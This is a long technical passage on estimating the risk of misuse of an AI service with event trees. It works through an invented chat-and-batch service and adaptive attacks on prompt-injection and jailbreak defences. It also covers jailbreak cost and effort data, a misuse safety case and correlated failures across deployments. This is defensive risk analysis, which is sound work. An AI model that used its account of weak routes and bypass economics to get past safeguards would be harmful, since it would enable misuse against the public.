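Ezell and colleagues show that a probability can sensibly describe someone's choice and account for that person's reasoning, but not that analysts estimate such probabilities well. The National Academies expressed similar doubts in a 2011 report on nuclear weapons sites. Estimating again after a defence is in place also comes too late to inform the decision to build it. To compare two defences in advance, the analyst needs an attack probability for each, which requires predicting how attackers would respond. An estimate based on present behaviour is therefore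 reasonable for describing the current risk, but a poor basis for choosing what to build.

### Two routes into the invented service

The invented company has this problem if its model can be reached by more than one route. Suppose it offers a chat service and a batch service, which answers files of requests overnight. Attempts through chat face all three safeguards, and if the misses are independent, a share of 0.002 gets through, as in the original tree. The output monitor doesn't cover the batch service, so attempts there face only the account screening and the input classifier, and a share of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 gets through. On either route, an attempt that gets through leads to harm with probability 0.05.

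The company's records show that 5% of the 200 attempts a year use the batch service. The expected harm is

200 × (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.02) × 0.05 = 0.029 events a year

If all the attackers moved to the batch service, it would be

200 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.2 events a year

Suppose the company can make only one improvement. It can cut the share of attempts that get through the chat route by a factor of ten, to 0.0002, or halve the share that get through the batch route, to 0.01.

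| Harmful events a year (invented numbers) | 5% of attempts use batch | 30% use batch | All use batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 0.029 | 0.074 | 0.2 |
| Chat ten times stronger | 0.012 | 0.061 | 0.2 |
| Batch pass rate halved | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.1 |

Strengthening chat cuts the estimate from 0.029 to 0.012 if the share of attackers using the batch service stays fixed at 5%, so it looks well worth doing. If all attackers use the batch service, strengthening chat doesn't lower the estimate at all, and the company should have worked on the batch service instead.

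Strengthening chat could increase harm if it drives attackers to the batch service. Harm rises above the original 0.029 once the batch share passes about 14%, which would happen if only 18 of the 190 attempts a year that now go through chat moved to batch.

These figures assume that the safeguards miss requests independently. With the overlap that the company measured between its retrained monitor and the classifier, about 0.0097 of attempts get through chat. If attackers then moved entirely to the batch service, the harm would roughly double, from 0.097 to 0.2 events a year, whereas under independence it would increase tenfold. The independence assumption makes the chat route look safer than it is, so it exaggerates what attackers gain by leaving it.

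If the company can afford it, the best solution is to extend the output monitor to the batch service. If the monitor works equally well there, 0.2% of attempts get through on both routes, and the expected harm is 0.02 events a year whichever route attackers choose.

### Building the choice into the tree

An analyst can add route choice to an existing event tree in four steps.

1. Mark each node as chance, attacker choice or defender choice. In the example, the company chooses the improvement and the attackers choose the route. Whether an attempt gets through, and whether harm follows, are matters of chance.

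2. Write down what attackers can see when they choose, and what they want. Users of the invented service see its refusals but not the classifier's scores. If attackers can test a route first, put a chance node for the test result before their choice, and make the later probabilities conditional on that result. As for what they want, some may be after the most harmful answer they can get, while others care more about keeping their account.

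3. Solve the tree backwards, starting from the end states. One attempt leads to harm with probability 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 through chat and 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 through the batch service. An attacker who wants to cause harm and knows these figures chooses the batch service, and would still do so after either improvement. One step further back, the company compares 0.2 events a year if it strengthens chat with 0.1 if it improves the batch service, and chooses the second.

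4. Repeat the calculation with different goals and different knowledge, and check whether the company's best choice changes.

The fourth step matters because the analyst is guessing at what attackers want and know. Suppose attackers need to ask follow-up questions, which the batch service doesn't allow, so an attempt that gets through it leads to harm with probability only 0.004. A batch attempt then leads to harm with probability 0.00008, less than the 0.0001 for chat, so attackers stay with chat and the total is 0.02 events a year. If the company makes chat ten times stronger, the batch service becomes the better route. The attackers move to it, and the total falls only to 0.016, a reduction of a fifth.

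The analyst can account for differences in what attackers know by putting a chance node before the attacker's choice. Suppose 30% of attempts come from people who know that the batch service is easier, and everyone else uses chat. The middle column of the table shows this case, in which improving the batch service is already the better investment.

With the original harm probability of 0.05 on both routes, improving the batch service is better whenever more than about 15% of attempts would go there. The company therefore only needs to judge whether a much stronger chat service would lead attackers to push the share above that level, which is easier for an expert or a red team to answer than what the exact share would be.

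### What worst-case models cost

A model that assumes every attacker finds the weakest route can greatly overstate the risk. The National Research Council says its approach gives a conservative estimate, and Brown and colleagues say the same of their approach, which allows attackers more freedom than they would really have. Real attackers may stick to a method they know, follow instructions someone else posted, or never hear of the batch service. For the invented company, the estimate of 0.2 events a year could be seven times the true figure.

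Preparing for the worst case can also lead a company to choose the wrong improvement. If 5% of attempts keep using the batch service whatever the company does, improving that service leaves 0.024 harmful events a year, while strengthening chat would leave 0.012. The opposite mistake is worse in this example. If every attacker moves to the batch service, strengthening chat leaves 0.2 events a year, while improving the batch service would leave 0.1.

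The DHS objection about attackers' limited knowledge is probably weaker for AI safeguards than for biological weapons. Terrorists can't release a pathogen several times to find out which method kills the most people, but a user can send the same request through two services and compare the answers. So analysts can reasonably assume that persistent attackers will find the easier route. Attackers may be much worse at judging which answers would actually help them cause harm, so for that judgment analysts should model what attackers believe, as DHS argued.

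What attackers believe also affects how much a company should disclose. Brown and colleagues suggest that a defender should publicise its ability to limit damage if doing so wouldn't change which attack is most attractive, since the publicity may deter attackers. If it would change the attackers' choice, secrecy may be worth more, although Brown and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict. The invented company may gain a little time if people wrongly assume that the output monitor covers the batch service, but only until someone tries an attack through that service.

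*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a later method, adversarial risk analysis, as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume both sides share the same knowledge. The analyst can then model an attacker with mistaken beliefs, but still has to decide how likely the attacker is to hold them.

A worst-case estimate can also be too low, because it covers only the routes and number of attempts the analyst included. If news of an easy route attracted another 100 attempts a year, the invented company's figure would rise from 0.2 to 0.3. The pass rates could also rise as attackers practised against each safeguard. If the company closed both routes, some attackers would probably move to another company's model, so the first company's figure would fall by more than the total harm would.

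The company should report both 0.029 events a year, which assumes the present pattern of attempts, and 0.2, which assumes that all attempts move to the batch service. It should also record which route each detected attempt uses and check the batch service's share after every change to the chat safeguards. Detected attempts may not be typical, particularly on a route with fewer safeguards, but a rise in that share from 5% towards 15% would be a good reason to work on the batch service next.

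## Estimating failure rates when attackers adapt to a safeguard

Attackers who stay on one route can also adapt, by rewording a refused request and trying again. The invented company measured its classifier's miss rate of 0.1 on a fixed list of 1,000 requests, and nobody reworded the requests it caught. That rate may be about right for people who copy old attacks. For more persistent attackers, the probability of getting through depends on their effort, their knowledge of the safeguards, the number of attempts they get and how recently the company updated its defences. The analyst therefore needs a curve of the probability of success against effort to work out a branch probability for the attackers the service is likely to face.

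### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences for language models. A few are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. Most are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or file that the model will read. The developers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing them on a fixed collection of known attacks or against an automated attacker with little computing power.

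Nasr and colleagues tested defences with automated adaptive attacks, which propose prompts, score the outcomes and use the best prompts to write the next batch. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat defences by hand. Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. For two defences based on careful prompting, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, it rose from 2% to 96%.

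An automated attacker also did better when it knew how a defence worked, beating one defence 95% of the time with exact knowledge of it and 76% of the time with none. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These high rates need adjusting before they go into an event tree. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how hard it was. Each rate also describes the result of a whole search, which can include many attempts, against a single defence. I would treat their results as the high-effort end of the curve and the fixed tests as the low-effort end. The curve's shape between those ends can depend on the method of attack, as it did with Alotaibi and Ahmed's two automated attackers.

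### How much effort a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for two models released six months apart. The experts got past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known method. The second model took them more than 7 hours and required a new method. A test that recorded only whether the experts succeeded would have rated the two models the same. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

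The time experts need to jailbreak a model on one subject doesn't carry over to others. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says testers took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse. The UK AI Security Institute has found other subjects much easier to jailbreak, partly because developers build some safeguards for a single subject. It expects novices to need far longer than its experts. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. In an event tree, that uncertainty belongs in the later branch for whether harm follows.

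*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured effort in dollars. In July 2026, the team, which works with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four models with two sets of attacks. A program assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known techniques, and experts assembled another 500 from the same techniques. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

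| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

For the two weaker models, expertise made an attack 12 and 26 times as likely to be universal. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit on what an attacker would probably have to spend. Timm and colleagues calculated it using the rule that if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The limit covers only attacks like the ones they tried. They ran fixed tests, without methods that adjust to the model's replies, so the zeros don't show how the two stronger models would do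 against an adaptive attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adds that the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

The cost also depends on how the attacker searches. In a more detailed calculation, Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Grok 4.5 would cost $719 if the attacker tested every candidate thoroughly, but $102 if the attacker first tried each candidate on eight requests and dropped those that failed on more than half. The calculation also allows for near-duplicates, because ten variants of one technique give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different techniques.

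OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure refusals by the model itself, which is only one layer of the service. Timm and colleagues tested the whole GPT-5.6 Sol service and found no universal jailbreak. They and OpenAI used different attacks and definitions of success, but an analyst who entered the 41% of requests that Sol failed to refuse as the miss rate of the whole service would probably be far too pessimistic.

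### Repeated attempts

In the invented company's original tree, a single attempt gets past all three safeguards with probability 0.002. If someone makes 500 independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.63

The analyst therefore has to know what counts as an attempt in the tree. If the 200 attempts a year are single requests, a per-request failure rate such as 0.002 is appropriate. If they are 200 people who each try 500 times, the estimate becomes 200 × 0.63 × 0.05 = 6.3 harmful events a year instead of 0.02.

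Real attempts by one person are not independent. Accounts are screened only once, so further requests from an accepted account don't create another chance for the screening to fail. Some requests may fail however often the person repeats them. But attackers learn from refusals, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. All rows in the next table start from the same 0.002.

| Invented assumption | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 500 |
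|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts are independent | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.63 |
| Screening decides once, the other two safeguards decide afresh each time | 0.002 | 0.019 | 0.20 |
| One request in ten passes with probability 0.02 per attempt, the rest never pass | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| A given request always passes or always fails | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| The probability doubles after every 100 attempts | 0.002 | 0.020 | over 0.99 |

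Differences in difficulty made two safeguards more likely to fail together, but here they make the attacker less likely to succeed, because the attacker may be repeating a request that can't work. This protection is weaker than it looks if the attacker can switch to another request that serves the same purpose.

Bans limit how far along a row an attacker gets. If the company closes an account after ten refusals, the chance of success per account is at most about 0.02 in any row. Someone who wants 500 attempts then needs 50 accounts, so the effect of bans depends on how much time and money it takes to open a new one.

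### From a curve to a branch probability

Since the right row is hard to know in advance, it is safer to measure success against effort directly. Suppose the company pays ten testers to attack the whole service for up to 40 hours each. One gets through within 5 hours, three within 20 and five within 40, so the curve has the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at those points. The company thinks that 70% of its attackers would spend 5 hours, 25% would spend 20 and 5% would spend 40. The branch probability for getting past all three safeguards is then

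0.7 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.17

and the harm is 200 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 1.7 events a year. This is above the upper bound of 1.0 that the company calculated from its stand-alone miss rates, because rates from a fixed list of requests were too low for people who keep trying.

The estimate is rough, since three successes among ten testers are compatible with a true probability from about 7% to 65%. The company knows only that the five testers who never got through would have needed more than 40 hours, so it shouldn't assume the curve levels off at 0.5 when extending it.

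### How a safety case turns effort into deterrence

Safeguards can also reduce harm by making people give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate this effect and use it to argue that risk stays below a chosen threshold. It considers attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who would need at least two weeks to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. The calculation has five steps.

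1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Testers try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. It scores each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

2. The developer measures account bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the testers. When a tester does something that would lead to a ban, the developer adds a time penalty and lets the tester continue. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use.

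3. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them into an estimate of E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

4. Experts estimate how many attempts novices start each year (a), the damage from a successful one (D) and how long people are willing to keep going. They also estimate how the probability of success grows with time, both without the model and with an unprotected version of it.

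5. The developer adds the delay to the curve for the unprotected model. If a novice makes Q requests per day with that model, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In words, a novice who would have reached some probability of success after r/Q days now reaches it E(r) days later. The expected annual damage is

a × D × (average of p_protected over the times people are willing to spend)

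To find the damage that the protected model adds, the developer calculates the same quantity for a world without the model and subtracts it.

A simplified, hypothetical example shows where the deterrence comes from. Suppose 1,000 people start such an attempt, and the safeguards delay them once, by two months, at the start. The table shows how many succeed.

| Time they are willing to spend | People | No model | Unprotected model | Protected model |
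|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 600 | 0 | 6 (1%) | 0 |
| Three months | 300 | 3 (1%) | 15 (5%) | 3 (1%) |
| Six months | 100 | 2 (2%) | 11 (11%) | 7 (7%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 5 | 32 | 10 |

The unprotected model adds 27 successes and the protected one adds 5. With the protected model, people who have only a month give up before they get useful help. Those with three months have one month left after the delay, so their success rate falls to that of someone who spends a month with the unprotected model.

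A seven-hour delay, like the one the UK AI Security Institute's experts faced, would hardly change this table, because everyone in it is willing to spend at least a month. Novices would probably take much longer than experts to find a bypass, but a developer who wants to count that extra time needs evidence for it. Novices may also copy a bypass someone else has found.

#### Response time

The delay can disappear suddenly if someone discovers a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by letting the safeguards fail all at once while novices are at different stages of their attempts. Risk rises gradually because people still need time to use the model's help. With their example parameters, it crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of identifying it, which leaves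 two months to notice the jailbreak.

That margin exists only for slow routes to harm. In the invented company's tree, harm can follow soon after an attempt gets through. If every attacker knows a bypass that defeats both the classifier and the monitor, account screening is the only safeguard left, and the expected rate of harm is 200 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 2 events a year. One such bypass raises the year's expected total from 0.02 to 0.18 if it lasts 30 days, or to 0.036 if the company closes it in three. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond fast enough to some threats, and they leave that problem open.

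#### The assumptions that matter most

The safety case depends on three main claims: that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route, that the safeguards and the response policy keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards stay in place. The first claim rests mainly on expert judgement, and testing the safeguards can't reveal a route that the experts missed.

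The estimate of how long people will persist is just as important. If 200 people in the invented table were willing to spend six months and only 500 would stop after one month, the protected model would add 10 successes instead of 5, even though the testers' results would be the same. Nobody has good data on how long would-be mass attackers persist, so this estimate should have a wide range.

The model also assumes that the number of attempts per year is fixed, and the simulation assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change it. If news of a bypass leads more people to make attempts, both the model and the simulation underestimate the risk. The model also assumes that the AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can choose conservative inputs. They call the calculation a toy model with highly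 uncertain parameters.

Finally, the testers have to be at least as capable and motivated as the novices they stand in for, because testers who give up early would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and give them no shares in the company. The testers could use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets, and could attempt the easiest requests first.

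### What a test report must state

Readers can use a pass rate in an event tree only if they can tell which attacker and system it describes. The last column shows what the invented company could write about its ten testers.

| Item | Why it matters | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | More time, money or accounts raise the pass rate | Up to 40 hours and 20 accounts per tester |
| Knowledge | Attackers who know the defence do better | General design of the safeguards, but no scores or code |
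| Safeguards running | One layer's rate isn't the rate for the whole stack | All three, with bans active |
| Definition of success | A single answer is easier to get than a reusable method | One complete answer to a listed request |
| Result | A total hides when the successes came | 1 tester by 5 hours, 3 by 20, 5 by 40; 5 never succeeded |
| Date and versions | The figure describes one state of the system | 2 March, with the version of the model and each safeguard |
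| Expiry | Attack methods improve even if the system doesn't change | 1 June, or any change to the model or safeguards |

A company with a written reference attacker can take the budget and knowledge from that description, so that later tests are comparable.

Testers often work under conditions that differ from an attacker's. For example, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the reasoning of its monitoring models, and turned off some protections so that testers could examine others. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a pass rate measured with some protections off applies only to the protections left on, and the extra information may make testers more successful than an outsider would be.

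The report should also give the grader's error rate. Timm and colleagues' automated grader missed about 24% of the successful attacks that human reviewers identified, so the paper's counts of successful attacks are probably too low.

### Signs that an estimate is out of date

A new model version is the most obvious reason to retest, and it can raise or lower the failure rate. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in the older model and none in the newer one, but they found a similar or larger number in the newer model for the other four subjects. A new product feature or a change to one safeguard can have the same mixed effect.

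Other signs come from outside the company, such as a published bypass or an automated tool that makes searching for one much easier. The price of jailbreaks is another sign. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the developer buy them on black markets whenever the price falls below what a novice might pay. If jailbreaks for the invented service started selling for $50, its 40-hour curve would no longer describe people who could buy one.

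The company can use its own records to test its estimate. If testers or bounty hunters succeed sooner than the curve predicts, that is a clear warning that the curve may be too optimistic. A fall in blocked requests is harder to interpret, because it could mean that fewer people are trying or that more are getting through. To find out which, the company could have people read a sample of the replies it allowed.

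When any of these signs appears, the company should retest before it relies on the old figure again. In the meantime, it can recalculate the tree assuming that the safeguards in doubt always fail. If those are the classifier and the monitor, the result is 2 harmful events a year, and the company can decide whether it would accept that rate until the retest is done.

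## Modelling one flaw repeated across many deployments

Deployments that use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how an AI model behaves, share the model's flaws. These can be bypasses or ordinary faults, such as misreading a certain kind of invoice. An event tree for one deployment can have the right branch probabilities and still mislead someone responsible for a million deployments, because it doesn't show which failures would happen together.

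### A million deployments

Suppose n = 1,000,000 deployments each have a probability p = 0.0001 of a serious failure in a given year (all numbers in this example are invented). On average, 100 fail each year. If they fail independently, the number of failures per year has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)) ≈ 10.

Now suppose that every failure comes from one shared flaw. The flaw appears in a given year with probability 0.01. If it does, each deployment fails with probability 0.01, which is the chance that it receives an input that triggers the flaw. A single deployment still fails with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, so its own event tree gives the same result as before.

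| Failures a year (invented numbers) | Independent | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Most years | 70 to 130 | 0 |
| One year in a hundred | about 125 or more | about 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 995 |

The correlation between any two deployments is tiny. Both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01² = 0.000001, so

φ = (0.000001 − 0.0001²) / (0.0001 × 0.9999) = 0.0099

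Someone who measured a φ of 0.01 between two deployments would probably treat them as independent. But a million deployments form about 500 billion pairs, and every pair adds to the variation in the total:

standard deviation of the total = √(np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)φ))

With a million deployments, the last bracket is about 9,900, which makes the standard deviation about 100 times what independence predicts.

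Past records are unlikely to reveal this flaw, because a company with it has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of seeing no failures in ten years. A mixture of causes is even harder to spot. Suppose that, of an average of 100 failures a year, 90 are independent and 10 come from a flaw that appears once in a thousand years and hits 10,000 deployments. The company would see about 90 failures a year, with no sign of a common cause. A beta factor estimated from those records would be zero, although a tenth of failures share a cause in the long run.

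An analyst can add the shared flaw to the tree as a single node at the start, with one branch for a year in which a serious flaw exists and one for a year in which it doesn't. The rest of the tree then gives a number of failures for each branch, and the analyst should report both numbers along with their average.

### When clustering changes the expected harm

Clustering affects the expected harm only when the harm from one failure depends on how many others happen at about the same time. If every failure does the same harm regardless, the expected harm depends only on the average number of failures.

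Suppose response teams can contain 500 failures a year. Independent failures practically never exceed that, so the average number that goes unhandled is zero. With the shared flaw, it is

0.01 × (10,000 − 500) = 95 a year

The size of the effect depends on how many failures teams can handle. Teams that could handle only 50 a year would leave an average of 50 unhandled if failures were independent and 99.5 with the shared flaw. Teams that could handle 11,000 a year would cope in both cases. How quickly the failures occur also matters, because a flaw might cause all its failures within a week, and teams that can handle 500 a year can handle only about ten in a week.

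Clustering can also reduce expected harm. Suppose the harm comes from dangerous instructions becoming public, and releases after the first add nothing. At least one deployment would release them practically every year if failures were independent, but only in one year out of a hundred with the shared flaw. An analyst therefore has to specify how harm grows with the number of failures before deciding whether correlation increases expected harm.

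### A bypass that attackers share

For the invented AI service, the most worrying shared flaw is a bypass that people can pass on to each other. Suppose someone finds one 0.5 times a year, and it defeats both the input classifier and the output monitor for 14 days, until the company closes it. With only the account screening left, harm runs at 2 events a year, as calculated earlier, so bypasses add

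0.5 × (14 / 365) × 2 = 0.038

or about 0.04 harmful events a year, nearly twice the original tree's total of 0.02.

That calculation assumes that people make no more attempts than usual. If news of the bypass raises attempts tenfold while it works, the bypass adds about 0.4 events a year instead. Calculating from yearly averages misses most of this increase. The average rate of attempts rises only from 200 to 235 a year, and the average share that gets through rises from 0.002 to 0.0058. Multiplying those two averages by 0.05 gives 0.07 harmful events a year, but the true total is 0.40. The difference comes from the covariance between attempts and success, because most of the extra attempts arrive in the two weeks when they are likely to work.

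The harm is also concentrated in those weeks. In such a fortnight, the company would face about 77 attempts, of which 15 would get past the screening. The expected number of harmful events is 0.77, with an 18% chance of two or more. A company that had planned for one event every fifty years could easily have nobody ready for two in a fortnight.

### How quickly a fix reaches every copy

The added harm is proportional to how long the bypass works, counted from its first use, not from the day the company notices it. With the tenfold rise in attempts, a bypass that works for three days adds 0.08 harmful events a year, one that works for 14 days adds 0.38, and one that works for 90 days adds 2.5.

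A company that runs every deployment itself can close a bypass everywhere with one change. If a company instead licenses the model to customers who run it on their own servers, each customer installs the fix at its own pace. Suppose half the deployments get the fix after 14 days and the other half after 90. The average is 52 days, but attackers who can find the unpatched deployments can use the bypass for 90 days. The analyst should therefore record how long the slowest deployments take to get the fix, as well as the average.

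Central patching has its own shared risk, because a faulty update reaches everyone as quickly as a good one. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand, so the disruption lasted for days. The model should therefore have separate entries for the time to withdraw a bad update and the time to repair the damage. This failure shows how far one update can reach, but it doesn't show how often AI updates will go wrong, because no AI model caused it.

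Staged release limits that risk. If the company in the central example gave a new version to 1% of deployments first, the shared flaw would make about 100 of those 10,000 fail, where one failure a year would be normal. The company could then stop the release. If this caught four flaws out of five, the average number of failures would fall from 100 to

0.01 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10,000) = 21 a year

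and the average number beyond the capacity of 500 would fall from 95 to 19.

Staging works best against flaws that a new version introduces and that show up quickly in ordinary use. It helps less against attackers, who can wait for the full release before using a bypass. It also delays urgent fixes. In the running example, with the tenfold rise in attempts, releasing a fix in stages over four extra days would add 0.11 harmful events a year. The company has to weigh that increase against the chance that the fix is faulty.

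Testing and staging can help only before the company publishes the weights. After that, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without the account screening, the classifier or the monitor, and can ignore any later version. If all 200 attempts a year used such copies, the tree would give 200 × 0.05 = 10 harmful events a year. That may be too high, because the 0.05 is for people capable enough to beat all three safeguards. But the company can't end this exposure by patching, so the analyst should add up the harm over all the years the published model remains useful to attackers.

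### Spreading deployments across different models

A company could also limit how many deployments share a flaw by using several models. The next table divides the million deployments equally among the models and keeps the average at 100 failures a year, with capacity to handle 500. In the last row, half the risk comes from a flaw that all the models share.

| Invented arrangement | Years with a flaw | Failures from one flaw | Average number unhandled |
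|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 10,000 | 95 |
| Four models, unrelated flaws | 4% | 2,500 | 80 |
| 25 models, unrelated flaws | 22% | 400 | 9 |
| 25 models, half the risk shared | 12% | 400 or 10,000 | 50 |

Using more models makes bad years more frequent but smaller. With four models, the average number of unhandled failures barely falls, because each flaw still causes 2,500 failures, far more than the teams can manage. With 25 models, each flaw causes few enough failures to handle, and the average drops to 9. But if half the risk comes from a flaw common to every model, about 50 failures a year still go unhandled, and adding more models would hardly reduce that number.

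Using a variety of models can protect against accidents but also give attackers more routes to choose from. If the invented service offered four models, and people found bypasses for each at the same rate, at least one bypass would be working about 7% of the time instead of 2%. Attackers who always switched to the vulnerable model would then cause about 0.15 extra harmful events a year instead of 0.04, even if they made no more attempts.

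Different models can also have more in common than their names suggest. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two AI systems may share: training data, an earlier model from which both descend, training methods, the tools and prompts around the model, the method for checking its work, and the standard for judging that work. Switching vendors changes the training methods and part of the model's ancestry, but it usually leaves much of the training data the same because vendors draw on the same public sources.

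### Tests of separately written programs

The majority-vote systems that Eckhardt and Lee analysed are built by N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether the versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work, accepted only programs that passed 200 random tests, and then ran every accepted program on the same million test cases.

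Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent replication. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

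Although the students worked separately, they made some of the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. In one, students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that the points are in line at 180 degrees as well as at zero. Knight and Leveson concluded that such faults came from misunderstanding geometry, not from an unclear specification. They tested only one small program and said their result might not extend to others. They also said that N-version programming could still work, though less well than if the versions failed independently.

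Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They had 23 models from several companies each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case entry test and were then tested on a million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

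When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. However, one program failed 10,469 times and alone accounts for 218 of the 387. Voting works well against an outlier like that because the other two programs can outvote it.

Voting was much less effective against the shared mistake. In each of the three languages, programs failed together on 419 cases, mainly because many of them used the wrong circle in a geometric test. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. If all 18 made this mistake, a random group of three would contain at least two of them 31% of the time, so groups would fail on about 131 of the 419 cases on average. That matches the measured average, so the shared mistake probably explains nearly all the failures that remained after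 voting. Groups of five would do only slightly better, because a majority would make the mistake 27% of the time.

Using different agents made little difference to how closely the failures matched. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs failed on exactly the same cases. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a broader test of twelve models on 224 problems in five languages. Programs from different models failed on more varied tests than programs from one model, but they still failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

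Testing can't confirm that very rare failures are independent, though it can reveal that they are dependent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* made this objection to claims about extremely reliable software. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in 100 million cases. To show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than that, a test would need about 300 million cases without a joint failure.

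### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of errors across language models, covering more than 350 of them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

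Comparing models with random choice probably exaggerates how much they share, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would tend to pick them too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher expects from independent models, and on which models and questions the study includes. The 60% figure also applies only when both models have failed, whereas an event tree needs the probability that both fail.

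In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. Because this is a small number of problems, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proves that these correlations can't determine how often all the models fail together, just as figures for pairs of safeguards couldn't determine how often all three miss.

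Other studies found strong dependence on quite different tasks:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in estimating quantities, and 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model. Averaging 30 different models was worth about 1.65 independent estimates.
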